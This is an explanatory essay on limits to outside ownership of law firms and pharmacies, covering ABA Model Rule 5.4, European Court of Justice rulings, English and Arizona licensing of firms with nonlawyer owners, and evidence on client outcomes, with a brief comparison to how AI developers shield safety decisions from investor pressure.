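# Limits on Outside Ownership in the Professions and the Independence of Safety Decisions at AI Developers

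## Why do some professions restrict who may own a practice?

Many professions limit who may own the firms their members work in. In nearly every American state only lawyers may own a law firm, and in Germany only pharmacists may own a pharmacy. Lawmakers and professional bodies say these limits protect clients and patients, because a lawyer or pharmacist who answers to an investor may give the advice that suits the investor. Similarly, some companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence have limited their investors' power because they do not want to make decisions about dangerous technology based on returns alone.

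An outside investor can give a law firm a reason to settle cases earlier than is best for its clients. Suppose a firm takes injury claims for a third of the winnings and has hundreds of similar clients. The defendant offers each client $30,000 now. The lawyers expect an average of $45,000 each, allowing for the chance of losing, if the clients wait two years for trial. A client would take home $20,000 now or $30,000 later, and the firm would collect $10,000 or $15,000. Now add an investor who paid for the advertising and expert witnesses and wants 25% a year on the money. To that investor, $10,000 today is worth as much as $15,625 in two years, which is more than the $15,000 fee expected from a trial, so the investor prefers to settle. For the client, waiting returns about 22% a year, far more than an ordinary saver could earn elsewhere. Some clients need cash at once or cannot bear the risk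 of a trial, but many would do better to wait.

Clients decide whether to settle, but most rely on their lawyer's advice, which an outside investor in the firm has a reason to influence. *Arizona's Alternative Business Structures*, a law-school blog post by Gallagher, lists investors pushing counsel to settle, or not to settle, among the risks of outside investment in law firms. She notes that firms that bring mass injury claims attract private equity because they carry large costs before any money comes in.

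The investor in this example is an outside owner, someone who holds a financial or voting interest in a firm but does not belong to the profession it practises. The lawyers owe their clients independent professional judgment, which means deciding on professional grounds, for the people the profession serves, and without direction from owners or other third parties. An ownership ban tries to secure that judgment by allowing only members of a profession to own a firm that practises it.

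### Model Rule 5.4 and its relatives

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, drafts model rules of conduct, which each state adopts or amends. Model Rule 5.4, which bans outside ownership, dates from 1983 and derives from canons of 1928. Nebraska adopted the rule almost word for word in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-505.4. Professional independence of a lawyer*, which has four paragraphs.

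Paragraph (a) bars a lawyer or law firm from sharing legal fees with a nonlawyer, with four exceptions. A firm may pay a dead lawyer's estate for a reasonable time. A lawyer who buys the practice of a dead, disabled or missing lawyer may pay the purchase price to that lawyer's representative. Nonlawyer employees may take part in a pay or retirement plan that depends on the firm's profits. A lawyer may share court-awarded legal fees with a nonprofit that employed, retained or recommended the lawyer in the matter. None of these exceptions would let the investor in the settlement example take a share of each fee.

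Under paragraph (b), a lawyer may not form a partnership with a nonlawyer if any of the partnership's work is the practice of law. A tax lawyer and an accountant therefore cannot become partners in a firm that practices law, even if nine tenths of its work is bookkeeping.

Paragraph (c) concerns third parties who recommend, employ or pay a lawyer to serve somebody else, such as an insurer paying for a policyholder's defence. The lawyer may accept payment but may not let the third party direct or regulate the lawyer's professional judgment.

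Paragraph (d) covers companies. A lawyer may not practise in a for-profit firm if a nonlawyer owns any interest in it, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to direct or control a lawyer's judgment. Even a single share held by a nonlawyer breaks the rule, unless the holder is an estate's representative who holds it temporarily.

Only paragraph (c) and the last item of paragraph (d) mention judgment. The rest of the rule forbids circumstances in which somebody might interfere with that judgment (a shared fee, a partnership, a share certificate, a seat on the board). According to the official comment in the American Bar Association's *Law Firms And Associations*, the limits on fee sharing are meant to protect independent judgment. Much of the dispute over ownership bans is therefore about whether a rule like paragraph (c), which forbids the interference itself, could protect judgment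 without the rest. According to Stanford Law School (2024), a task force in Arizona found that "no compelling reason exists" for keeping Rule 5.4, because other ethical rules already protect independent judgment and the public, and the state could strengthen them. Arizona's supreme court repealed the rule in 2020 and now licenses alternative business structures, which are law firms that nonlawyers may wholly or partly own or manage.

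Other professions set different limits on outside ownership. Many American states apply the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, a mixture of statutes, court decisions and licensing rules that bars companies not owned by doctors from practising medicine or, in the stricter states, from employing doctors to do it. Investors have found ways around it. German law grants a pharmacy licence only to a pharmacist, who must run the main shop in person and may add up to three branches nearby. The rules for audit firms are looser. European Union law requires approved auditors or audit firms to hold a majority of the votes, and most American states require certified accountants to hold a majority of the firm, so outsiders may own the rest. Some countries also let outsiders own part of a law firm, and Stanford Law School lists ceilings on nonlawyer ownership of 49% in Scotland, 33% in Italy, 25%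 in Spain and 10% in Denmark. A majority rule or a ceiling makes sense if the danger is outside control, while a total ban makes sense only if a minority stake is dangerous too.

### How an owner can affect a judgment

Which assumption is right depends on how an owner's wishes reach the person who makes the decision. An owner can influence that person through at least six channels. Judges of the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, discussed most of them in *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes and Others* (2009), about pharmacies, and *Halmer Rechtsanwaltsgesellschaft UG v Rechtsanwaltskammer München* (2024), about law firms.

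1. Direct instruction. The owner tells the professional to settle the case, dispense the drug or sign the accounts. New York's highest court had this in mind in 1910, when it objected that a lawyer working for a law-practising corporation would take directions from the corporation instead of the client.
2. Hiring and dismissal. Under the German law on limited companies, the shareholders' meeting appoints and dismisses the directors. An owner with that power can pick people who already agree and replace those who do not.
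3. Pay. A bonus for each closed case or each item sold rewards a particular answer without anyone having to ask for it.
4. Budgets. An owner can cut operating costs. A law firm that cannot afford expert witnesses has to settle, whatever its lawyers think of the offer.
5. Directors' legal duties. German directors must observe the limits that the shareholders' decisions place on their authority. Company law in many countries also obliges directors to serve the company's interests, which they often read as its financial interests. A director may conclude that the law requires the profitable choice.
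6. The threat to withdraw money. An investor who finds the return too low can leave or refuse the next round of funding. The managers know this, so the investor may never need to say it.

Information makes all six more effective. German law entitles every shareholder to see the company's accounts and documents on request, and the articles of association cannot remove that right. In a law firm, this right conflicts with the client's right to confidentiality.

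Rules can close some of these channels more easily than others. A regulator can forbid instructions, and a lawyer who received one can produce the email. Dismissals also leave a record, although the reason for them may be hard to prove. A tight budget looks the same whether the owner wanted to influence a case or save money. The threat to withdraw leaves no trace and does not depend on votes, so a 10% shareholder in Denmark who could not dismiss anybody could still threaten to sell.

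### The case for a ban, in two judgments

The EU treaties protect the freedom to set up a business in another member state and to invest across borders. An ownership ban restricts both, so a government that wants to keep such a ban must show that it serves an important public interest, that it is suited to that purpose, and that no milder rule would work as well. This test has made the European Court of Justice the place where governments have had to defend their bans against detailed criticism.

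The pharmacy case began in June 2006, when the German state of Saarland licensed a branch pharmacy in Saarbrücken to DocMorris, a Dutch company that sold medicines by mail order. DocMorris had to put a qualified pharmacist in charge of the shop. Individual pharmacists and their associations sued because German law required a pharmacy's owner, as well as its manager, to be a pharmacist. DocMorris and the European Commission answered that Germany could protect patients equally well with milder rules, namely a pharmacist on the premises, compulsory insurance, inspections and penalties.

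The European Court of Justice sided with the pharmacists. It reasoned that medicines can do serious harm if people take them unnecessarily or wrongly, and that patients cannot tell at the time, so a state may act before it has full proof of the risk. The Court conceded that a pharmacist who owns a shop wants a profit like anyone else, but it found that training, experience and responsibility temper that wish. Much of the argument rests on responsibility. A pharmacist who breaks the rules risks both the value of the business and the right to work in the profession, whereas an outside owner risks only the investment. An outside owner might therefore press employed pharmacists to sell off stock that is no longer profitable to keep, or cut costs in ways that affect how the shop supplies medicines. A manufacturer that owned pharmacies might push its own products.

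The Court did not accept that milder rules would work as well as the ban, for reasons that match the channels above. Germany could reasonably fear that a legal guarantee of independence would not hold in practice, because employees find it hard to oppose their employer. Insurance pays the patient after the harm but does not stop the owner from pressuring employees. The Court added that the Commission had not described any specific system of controls that would be as effective as the ban.

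DocMorris and the Commission also called the German law inconsistent, because it let a pharmacist's heirs keep a shop for up to twelve months and let hospitals run their own pharmacies. The Court accepted both exceptions, since the heirs need a qualified pharmacist in charge throughout, and hospitals supply their own patients and have no reason to profit at their expense. Four years earlier, the Court had struck down a Greek rule that an optician must own at least half of an optician's shop. It saw no conflict between the two rulings, because unnecessary medicine does far more harm than unnecessary glasses. On this reasoning, the case for a ban is stronger when the harm is more severe and harder for the victim to notice.

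The second case tested the argument against a firm that had tried to block outside influence by contract. Daniel Halmer, a German lawyer, owned all of a small law company. In March 2021 he transferred 51 of its 100 shares to SIVE, an Austrian company that was not a law firm, apparently to pay for developing a legal service built on new technology. He also rewrote the articles of association so that only lawyers could manage the firm. Shareholders could not influence how the directors practised, including which clients they took, whether through instructions, contracts or threats of disadvantage. Changing these protections required a unanimous vote, as did removing a director without serious reasons, so SIVE could do neither alone. Anyone who saw a client's secrets was bound by the duty of confidentiality. Despite these protections, the Munich Bar Association struck the firm off its register.

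The Bavarian lawyers' court that heard Halmer's challenge doubted that the ban was necessary, given such articles, but the European Court of Justice held in December 2024 that Germany could keep it. The judges reasoned that an investor who thought the return too low might threaten to withdraw unless the firm cut costs or took on a certain type of client. They held that "such a threat is sufficient" to show an ability to exert influence, even if only indirectly. Halmer's articles dealt in some detail with instruction and dismissal, but they could not oblige SIVE to leave its money in the firm. A state was entitled to conclude that such protections might be insufficient in practice, especially where the investor holds a majority.

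This is a strong argument about incentives, and it explains why a rule like paragraph (c) might fall short. It is weaker as evidence, because the judges in neither case found that outside owners had harmed anyone. They asked whether a government could reasonably fear harm, and they left other governments free to decide otherwise.

### Professionals want money too

The Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers (APRL, 2024), a group of American specialists in legal ethics, has asked the ABA to let lawyers share fees with nonlawyers. Its main objection to the current rule is that lawyers who own firms also press their colleagues for income, and that many lawyers are influenced by their own finances. In the settlement example, a partner who had borrowed at a high rate to fund the cases would make the same calculation as the investor and reach the same conclusion. APRL sees no reason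 why lawyers who can stay independent under pressure from other lawyers could not do so under pressure from nonlawyers.

The existing exceptions support the case against restricting ownership. Insurers pay lawyers to defend policyholders and send them all their work. Companies employ lawyers whose whole salary comes from a single client. When a law firm defaults on a bank loan, even technically, the loan terms often give the bank far more power over the practice than a shareholder would have. An ABA commission that studied partnerships between lawyers and other professionals also thought few observers would question the independence of lawyers who work for corporations or unions, according to New York Legal Ethics' *ABA Commission*.

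From the pharmacy judgment, defenders of the ban can argue that a partner who betrays clients can lose the right to practise, which an investor does not have. The strength of this argument depends on how often regulators actually punish bad advice. The Bavarian court also noticed a gap in it, because German law set no minimum amount of work for a lawyer who owned part of a firm. A lawyer could therefore contribute very little and pursue returns as single-mindedly as any fund. A newer German code even lets lawyers go into practice with journalists, artists and boat pilots. The European judges did not consider this rule because the older code governed the case.

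APRL's exceptions are harder to interpret than the group allows. They may show that lawyers can withstand financial pressure, or equally that the ban leaves much harmful pressure in place. Choosing between these readings requires data on what happens to clients, and for most of the rule's history there were none. APRL says that no known data support the fear of lost independence, but a lack of studies is not evidence that outside ownership is safe.

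A second criticism of the ban is that it benefits lawyers rather than the public. *Auto Clubs and the Lost Origins of the Access-to-Justice Crisis*, a history by Engstrom and Stone in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes the legal departments that American motoring clubs ran in the early twentieth century. Salaried lawyers advised members, defended them in court and brought their claims after crashes, all for the annual membership fee. When the American Automobile Association surveyed 84 clubs for a report of March 1931, only four had received a complaint from a local bar association and twelve from individual lawyers. Within a decade, bar associations had closed the departments through lawsuits, arguing that even a licensed lawyer broke the law by serving the public as a corporation's employee. Engstrom and Stone conclude that lawyers acted to protect their livelihoods during the Depression,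 not because the clubs had harmed their members.

Some lawyers within the ABA had a similar suspicion. In the early 1980s the Kutak Commission, which drafted the Model Rules, proposed allowing lawyers to share fees with nonlawyers and remarked that the old prohibitions might look like "economic protectionism". The ABA adopted the ban anyway. *Nonlawyer Investment in the Legal Economy* (Schnabel, Gunter and Hurney) traces later attempts at reform, including a commission that gave up in 2012 because it found no "sufficient basis" for change. The ABA reaffirmed the rule again in 2022.

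The history gives reason to doubt the profession's account of its own motives, but it is less informative about investors. The motoring clubs employed lawyers as a service to members, not to earn a fund 25% a year. Their record is evidence against a rule that excludes every outside employer, but only weak evidence against one aimed at purely financial owners. Groups on both sides of the debate also have interests at stake. APRL's members include counsel to businesses that nonlawyers own. On the other side, the Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, defends Rule 5.4 by arguing that litigation funders want to own law firms so they can control lawsuits and profit from them. The Chamber represents companies that such lawsuits often target.

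### The same question at an AI developer

Developers of advanced AI make similar decisions. A safety judgment is a developer's decision about whether and how to train, test, use internally, release or withdraw a model, given its risks. Suppose the staff testing a new model ask for two more months to understand something it did. The delay would reduce revenue and might let a rival launch first. Investors can press for an early release through the same six channels that lead to an early settlement. The people who would bear the risk are in a worse position than the law firm's clients, because most of them have no contract with the developer and do not know that anyone is making the decision.

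An ownership ban has no obvious equivalent at AI developers. Their staff do not belong to a licensed profession for which a law could reserve the shares, and no professional body can strike off an executive who releases a model too soon. Insiders, like investors, lack the second stake that the European judges relied on. Developers also need far more capital than their own staff could supply.

They have turned to company law instead. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people it affects and a stated public benefit. This changes the fifth channel, the directors' legal duties. Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit appoints and can remove a for-profit company's directors, so investors do not control the second channel at board level. OpenAI combines the two, while Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with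 a trust in place of the nonprofit. Both companies accept outside investment and try to limit the power it gives investors, much as Halmer did when he rewrote his firm's articles.

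## How do England and Arizona license law firms with outside owners?

Daniel Halmer wrote the limits on his investor himself, and no regulator examined the investor beforehand or checked afterwards that it kept to them. England and Arizona allow outside owners in law firms but do not leave the limits to the firm. They use entity regulation, which means licensing and supervising the firm and its owners as well as the individual lawyer. An investor has no right to practise that a regulator could take away, so entity regulation lets the regulator revoke the firm's licence and, in England, its approval of the investor.

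Alder is a hypothetical law firm that handles injury claims for a third of what its clients win. Three lawyers own 40% of it, and Kestrel, an investment company, holds the other 60% of the shares and votes. One of Kestrel's executives, who is not a lawyer, sits on Alder's board. Alder applies for a licence in England and another in Arizona.

### The English licence

Under Part 5 of the *Legal Services Act 2007*, most of which took effect in October 2011, a law firm in England and Wales is subject to licensing as an alternative business structure (ABS) if even one nonlawyer manages it or holds a share in it. The Legal Services Board oversees the legal regulators, some of which can issue these licences. The best known is the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA).

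A regulator may grant a licence only if it expects the firm to follow the regulator's rules. Each licence specifies which legal work the firm may do, and carries a condition that the firm's managers, employees and nonlawyer owners meet their obligations under the Act and the rules. So if Kestrel breaks a rule that binds it as an owner, Alder has broken the terms of its licence.

Under Schedule 13 to the *Legal Services Act 2007*, a nonlawyer needs the regulator's approval to hold a "material interest", which means at least 10% of the shares or votes in the firm or its parent company, or a smaller holding that gives significant influence over the management of either. Regulators also count the holdings of associates, such as a spouse, an employee or anyone who has agreed to vote with the holder. The SRA's *Does your interest in a licensed body require approval?* gives the example of a married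 couple, both nonlawyers, who each need approval because they hold 5% each. A shareholder with less than 10% may also need approval if an agreement with the other owners includes a veto over important decisions.

Kestrel needs approval. It is also Alder's parent company because it holds a majority of the votes, so anyone who owns 10% of Kestrel needs approval too, even though 10% of 60% is only 6% of Alder. Private equity investors often hold a firm through several layers of companies, which makes the checks harder. According to Legal Futures' *LSB reviews hurdles faced by non-lawyers who want to own ABSs*, the SRA was unsure how far up such a chain it had to check.

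Kestrel must pass three tests to win approval. Its stake must not compromise the Act's objectives for legal services, the stake must not compromise the professional duties of Alder and its lawyers, and Kestrel must otherwise be a fit and proper owner. The regulator looks at Kestrel's honesty, finances, associates and any earlier disqualification. It has to approve the stake without conditions if Kestrel passes, and may refuse or attach conditions if Kestrel fails. Anyone who knowingly gives the regulator false information during the application risks up to two years in prison.

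These tests are better at screening out dishonest investors than impatient ones. A regulator could in principle refuse an owner whose plans would push lawyers into breaking their duties. But wanting a 25% annual return does not make an investor dishonest or insolvent, so the investor in the settlement example would probably pass. The Act itself sets no ceiling on outside ownership, although it lets regulators impose one.

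Once a firm is licensed, section 90 forbids its nonlawyer owners, managers and employees from doing anything that "causes or substantially contributes to" a breach of professional duty by the firm or its lawyers. This applies even to a shareholder who never visits the firm, and a person can violate it without giving a direct order.

The firm must also have two officers who watch for breaches. Under section 91, the Head of Legal Practice must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm keeps to its licence, that its lawyers meet their professional duties and that its nonlawyers obey section 90. If a nonlawyer breaks section 90, the Head must report it to the regulator as soon as reasonably practicable. The Head of Finance and Administration has the equivalent duty under section 92, but only for the rules on accounts.

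### Arizona's licence

The Arizona Supreme Court replaced Rule 5.4 with the scheme in *Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2020), which took effect in January 2021. The court rewrote parts of it in March, June and December 2025, in three orders all titled *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration § 7-209* (2025), and again in March 2026.

The Arizona Supreme Court's staff first check an applicant's documents and can run credit and criminal-record searches. A Committee on Alternative Business Structures then recommends approval or refusal, and the court decides. Since June 2025 the court has required every applicant to show that its licence would serve at least one of five purposes. These include access to legal services, innovation and "investment capital to support the delivery of legal services", so Alder could meet this requirement by showing that Kestrel's money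 will pay for expert witnesses.

The committee must also be satisfied that the firm's structure and policies will let lawyers act independently, decide in their clients' best interests and keep clients' secrets. Halmer's articles of association were meant to secure much the same things. In Arizona, an outside body reviews such provisions before the firm gets its licence and again at renewal.

Arizona vets a firm's major owners and anyone with the authority to make decisions for the firm. It calls these people "authorized persons", whereas in England the term means people whom a regulator has authorised to do legal work. The threshold for a major owner was at first 10% of the economic interests in the firm, but in December 2025 the Arizona Supreme Court raised it to 25% and limited it to direct interests.

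The change does not affect Kestrel, which holds 60%, or its executive on the board. But someone who owns 10% of Kestrel is no longer vetted unless they can also influence how Alder operates. If three unconnected funds held 20% each instead of Kestrel's 60%, England would vet all three, as Arizona would have before the change. Arizona now would not vet any of them on the size of its stake alone. An applicant must still disclose its ties to any parent company and its officers, directors and owners, so the court may know who the funds are without having investigated them.

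In another respect, Arizona's definition is broader than England's 10% test. A company that provides management services or property to a law firm in return for a share of the firm's revenue or profits holds an economic interest, even if it owns no shares. Since December 2025, however, the definition has excluded lenders that have no ownership stake or decision-making authority.

Each firm needs a compliance lawyer, a role similar to the English Head of Legal Practice. This lawyer must have real authority in the firm, may serve no more than three firms at once, and must not have been disbarred or suspended in the past ten years. The job includes supervising the firm, reporting substantial breaches to the State Bar, and auditing the firm's policies and procedures every six months. The State Bar of Arizona's *A Best Practices Guide for the Compliance Lawyer* also recommends regular training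 for nonlawyer owners. Each year, court staff may audit some firms, chosen at random or because of a particular concern, and ask for the compliance lawyer's reports.

A code of conduct forbids the firm, its major owners and its decision-makers from interfering with lawyers' professional independence. It also makes every owner and manager individually responsible for the firm's compliance, so nonlawyers have the same responsibility for ethical service as the firm and can be disciplined if they fail to meet it.

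Arizona's newest restrictions come from a March 2026 order of its Supreme Court, *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026). A licence must now at least partly benefit people in Arizona, and the firm's lawyers must provide some legal services. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) explains that a firm can no longer use its licence only to refer clients to other lawyers. Rippetoe's *Ariz. Judicial Council OKs ABS Rules Despite Bar Concerns* (2026) reports that the State Bar thought the new rules were too weak.

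In 2020 the Utah Supreme Court set up a regulatory sandbox, a temporary, supervised pilot in which firms could try nonlawyer ownership and let nonlawyers provide some legal services. The court hoped that market forces would bring legal help to people who could not get it. Under its *Rule 11-704*, a committee reviews each application and the court gives final approval. Unlike Arizona, Utah did not subject nonlawyer owners to the lawyers' code of conduct. The ABA Journal reported that the court first allowed two years for the pilot and later seven, but changed the terms four years after the launch. Applicants must now offer something new that reaches people the legal market serves badly. Raising capital for an ordinary practice would not be enough, although it is enough in Arizona.

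### What a 60% investor may decide

Kestrel keeps most of an ordinary owner's power in both England and Arizona. It can use its 60% of the votes to choose most or all of Alder's directors. It can then act through them to set the budget and the lawyers' pay, borrow money, distribute profits and choose which kinds of claim the firm takes. The SRA treats decisions about strategy, profits and the removal of managers as part of directing a firm's overall policy. Someone with that power may need approval, but being approved does not require them to give up the power.

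Kestrel may not control the advice a lawyer gives a client, such as whether a client who was hurt in a factory should accept $30,000. It can, however, decide that Alder will take no more factory accident cases from next year.

### If the investor orders lawyers to settle

Suppose Alder has 300 clients, each with the same $30,000 offer as in the settlement example. Kestrel's executive emails the lawyers and tells them to settle every case by the end of June. The lawyers obey and advise all 300 clients to accept, including those who could afford to wait.

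In England, the lawyers have broken their professional duties, and Kestrel has broken section 90 by causing them to do so. The Head of Legal Practice must report Kestrel. The regulator can then demand documents from Kestrel as well as Alder, and can ask the High Court to enforce the demand.

Under section 95, the regulator can fine a licensed firm, its managers and its employees, and a director is a manager. It can therefore fine Alder, the lawyers who obeyed and the executive who sent the email. The Legal Services Board sets the maximum fine. Under section 99, the regulator can disqualify the lawyers and the executive from managing or working for any licensed firm. It can also suspend or revoke Alder's licence.

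Kestrel itself is harder to punish. The regulator cannot fine a company that merely owns shares, and disqualification bars people from jobs in law firms but not from owning them. The regulator has to use Schedule 13 instead. It can object to Kestrel's stake on the ground that Kestrel no longer passes the approval tests. If Kestrel keeps the shares anyway, the regulator can suspend their votes and dividends and ask the High Court to order a sale. The sale would have to end Kestrel's material interest by cutting its stake from 60% to below 10%. The court must wait until any appeal is over. Kestrel would then lose control of Alder but receive the proceeds of the sale, minus the costs.

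In Arizona, the State Bar investigates and prosecutes cases, and a disciplinary judge, a hearing panel or the supreme court decides them. The deciding body can order Alder to compensate its clients, fine it up to $1,000,000, suspend its licence for up to three years or revoke it. Kestrel can also be disciplined in its own name, because the code makes owners individually responsible. But the clause on fines applies to Alder, the licence holder, so a fine would affect Kestrel only by reducing the value of its shares in Alder.

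A rough calculation from the settlement example suggests that the size of such a fine matters less than whether anyone finds out about the order. At 25% a year, Kestrel values a $15,000 fee in two years at $9,600 today, so a $10,000 fee now is worth $400 more to it per case, or $120,000 over 300 cases. Kestrel takes 60% of that gain and bears 60% of any fine, so the maximum fine makes the order unprofitable if the chance of having to pay it is above 12%. Compensation or the loss of the licence would lower that threshold. The clients would lose far more than Kestrel gains. Each would take home $20,000 now instead of an expected $30,000 in two years, a total loss of $3 million.

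Revoking the licence is the heavier threat, but it is awkward to carry out because the three lawyers would lose their firm and 300 clients would have to find new counsel in the middle of their cases. England's forced sale avoids this by removing the investor and leaving the firm open.

The two sets of rules differ if the lawyers refuse the order. In England, no lawyer has broken a professional duty, so Kestrel has arguably not broken section 90 either. The regulator could still treat the email as evidence that Kestrel's stake puts lawyers' compliance with those duties at risk. Arizona forbids any action that interferes with lawyers' independence, which may well include an order that nobody obeys.

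Both systems rely on someone inside the firm to report misconduct. In England, the Head of Legal Practice has to report the majority owner, whose directors may control the Head's salary and job. Sections 91 and 92 do not protect either officer from dismissal. In Arizona, a board controlled by Kestrel could also push out the compliance lawyer, but it could not install a friendlier one without the committee's approval. The half-yearly audits are of limited help because they check policies and procedures, which would not show a spoken order to settle.

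### Pressure without an order

Kestrel could influence how Alder handles its cases without sending an email. It could have Alder's board halve the budget for expert witnesses, pay a bonus for each case closed within a year, or mention that next year's funding depends on how much cash Alder brings in this year.

Section 90 could cover a budget cut or a bonus if the regulator can show that the cut or bonus substantially contributed to a breach. But the breach may be hard to find. A claim is weaker at trial without an expert, so a lawyer who can no longer pay for one may be giving sound advice when recommending the $30,000. The owner's decision has left the client worse off, yet the lawyer may have done nothing wrong. A bonus leaves better evidence, and Arizona's committee could ask about bonuses when it reviews the firm's policies.

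If Kestrel wants something that would break the professional rules, Alder's directors can answer that it would endanger the licence and therefore the company. They can't use that argument when Kestrel wants the more profitable of two lawful choices.

Neither system obliges Kestrel to keep funding the firm. English regulators check an investor's finances, and Arizona requires firms to monitor their own financial stability. These checks may prevent a collapse, but they do not stop an investor with money from threatening to withhold it. The European judges accepted this threat as a reason for Germany to keep its ban.

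| Channel of influence | Safeguards in England | Safeguards in Arizona | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | Section 90; reports by the Head of Legal Practice; fines and disqualification | Ban on interfering with lawyers' independence; reports by the compliance lawyer; fines and loss of the licence | Little, if someone reports the order |
| Hiring and dismissal | Approval of owners from 10%; suspension of votes and forced sale | Vetting of owners from 25%; committee approval of a new compliance lawyer | Much: a majority owner can still replace directors and, through them, staff |
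| Pay | Section 90, if the pay scheme contributes to a breach | Review of the firm's policies at licensing and renewal; half-yearly audits | Bonuses that favour quick settlements without a provable breach |
| Budgets | Section 90, if the cut contributes to a breach; the Head of Finance and Administration checks accounts, not whether spending is adequate | Ban on interference; duty to monitor the firm's finances | Most cuts, because the lawyer's advice may be correct on the money available |
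| Directors' legal duties | Licence condition that the firm, its managers and its owners obey the rules | Code of conduct that binds the firm and its decision-makers | Choices between lawful options |
| Threat to withdraw money | Check on the investor's finances, which does not address the threat | Duty to monitor financial stability, which does not address the threat | Fully open |

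## What happened to clients after outsiders could own law firms?

Regulators in England and Arizona can punish an owner who orders lawyers to settle, but they cannot stop an owner from threatening to withhold money. England licensed its first firms with outside owners in 2012 and Arizona in 2021, so both should by now offer some evidence of what clients gained or lost.

The answer depends on which outcome one looks at. Suppose Kestrel's money improves access by letting Alder advertise and take on 200 injured people who would otherwise have had no lawyer. Alder's lawyers file every claim on time and return every call, so the quality of service is good. Kestrel then hints that next year's funding depends on how much cash Alder brings in this year, and the lawyers advise clients to accept offers they would once have told them to refuse. The owner has interfered with the lawyers' judgment, but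 the clients may well recommend the firm to their friends because their lawyers were polite and they received a cheque.

### Who took up the licences

Arizona had 19 licensed firms in mid-2022 and 72 in May 2024, according to Austin Lawyer's *Bending the Rules*. In the Stanford Law School study *Legal Innovation After Reform*, Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca (2025) counted 136 in April 2025. A year later, the state had approved more than 150 applications (The Washington Times, 2026).

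In the study, 64% of these firms were traditional law firms that had added nonlawyer owners, new capital or new services, according to LawNext's *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025). Another 21 were companies such as LegalZoom, which sold legal documents online before it hired lawyers. Some of the rest combine law with accounting or financial planning.

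Not all nonlawyer owners are investors like Kestrel. *Legal Innovation After Reform*, an earlier Stanford study by Engstrom, Ricca and colleagues (2022), describes a Utah bankruptcy lawyer who wanted to give a longtime paralegal a 10% stake. Another Utah lawyer was retiring and wanted to sell the firm to a son-in-law who had managed it for years. These cases provide little evidence about private equity.

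In 2025, litigation funders, venture capital firms or private equity firms clearly owned at least part of 17 of Arizona's 136 firms. About half of the 136 appeared to have no such involvement, even indirectly, and the ties of the remaining 50 or so were less clear. Of the 17, 14 handled injury claims or similar work for a share of the winnings. These are the firms that the settlement example describes, and there are so few of them that the average for all 136 could look good even if they served their clients badly. Arizona does not limit which areas of law its licensed firms may enter, according to Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025). Larger investors have since arrived, including a subsidiary of the asset manager Franklin Templeton, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tracking the Highs and Lows in ABS World* (2025).

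The best-known licence holder is KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. In early 2025 the Arizona Supreme Court (2025) licensed KPMG Law US, which sells legal services to businesses, partly using AI. The Stanford researchers had suggested in 2022 that KPMG might find the Arizona market too small, but KPMG also wanted to work outside the state. When the State Bar tried to tie licences more closely to Arizona, KPMG objected that a narrower scope would hold back innovation, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG Opposes Proposed Limits on Its Legal Work Outside Arizona* (2026).

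### Price and access

Supporters of outside ownership mainly hoped it would bring affordable legal help to people who had none. In 2022, 48 of the 57 firms that Arizona and Utah had authorised said they served consumers or small businesses, and 28 offered or planned flat fees or subscriptions. One Utah firm sold small businesses access to a team of lawyers for a $9 subscription. By 2025, 116 of Arizona's 136 authorised firms planned to serve individuals.

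These numbers come mostly from applications, so they show what firms planned to sell, not whether clients paid less. They also include injury firms among those serving individuals, and 75 of the 136 proposed to do at least some injury or contingency-fee work. A person with a strong injury claim could already hire a lawyer without paying in advance, so another firm with a larger advertising budget gives that person more choice but not much more access to legal help.

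People with little money gained more in Utah, where four of the 11 firms still in the state's pilot in 2025 offered them free services. Those four firms relied on trained nonlawyers to give legal help, which Utah allowed under a separate rule change, so their work is weak evidence about the effects of outside investment.

Rasa Legal, which clears old criminal records for $250, may be the best example in favor of outside investment. Its chief executive, Noella Sudbury, told Arizona officials in a letter that outside capital had paid for the technology and scale that make this price possible. The letter appears in the same collection as Taylor Bell's *ACJA Forum Comment* (2026). Sudbury was arguing against a restriction on her own business and didn't give a competitor's price. Her explanation is still plausible, because software costs a lot to build and little to reuse.

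England's longer record is mixed. Engstrom and colleagues reviewed the official evaluations in 2022. The Legal Services Board found in 2020 that firms with outside owners were more likely than others to offer fixed fees and low-cost services that use technology. But another study from the same year found that the reforms had done little to increase competition. Only a third of the providers in a 2018 survey said technology had cut their costs. The government also cut legal aid spending by 46% between 2010–11 and 2015–16, as the new firms were starting, so nobody can cleanly separate the effect of outside owners on access from that of the cuts.

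Nick Robinson was less hopeful in *When Lawyers Don't Get All the Profits* (2016), which compares England, Australia and the United States. He found little evidence that outside ownership had done much for people who lacked legal help. Many of them have too little money, or too complicated a problem, to attract an investor. Outside owners had instead concentrated in particular fields, such as injury claims.

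### Complaints and discipline

Evidence on the quality of service comes mainly from complaints. For the 2022 study, the Stanford researchers read the applications and other public documents of all 57 firms (19 in Arizona and 39 in Utah, with one in both) and interviewed 18 American firms and 19 English ones. They relied on the regulators' figures for harm to clients. Arizona reported no complaints. Utah reported 11, or one for every 2,123 services, and classed six of them as possible harm from a legal service. The other five concerned matters such as a provider's tone.

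The researchers concluded that this was about the same rate as for ordinary lawyers, but that conclusion rests on an arithmetic error. They combined a 2018 survey that suggested one complaint for every 15 lawyers with a rough estimate that a lawyer provides 215 services a year, and derived one complaint per 2,150 services. The correct result is 15 times 215, or one complaint per 3,225 services. By that figure, Utah's firms drew about 50% more complaints per service than ordinary lawyers did.

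Even with this correction, the comparison is too rough to show whether Utah's firms were better or worse. With only eleven complaints, the difference could be due to chance, and a "service" can be anything from a short answer to a whole lawsuit.

By April 2025 Utah had recorded 20 complaints, or one for every 5,869 services, a lower rate than either estimate for ordinary lawyers. But Utah's pilot also let nonlawyers and software give legal advice, so its figures reflect both that change and outside ownership. In Arizona, regulators had disciplined two firms and their compliance lawyers over procedures and oversight.

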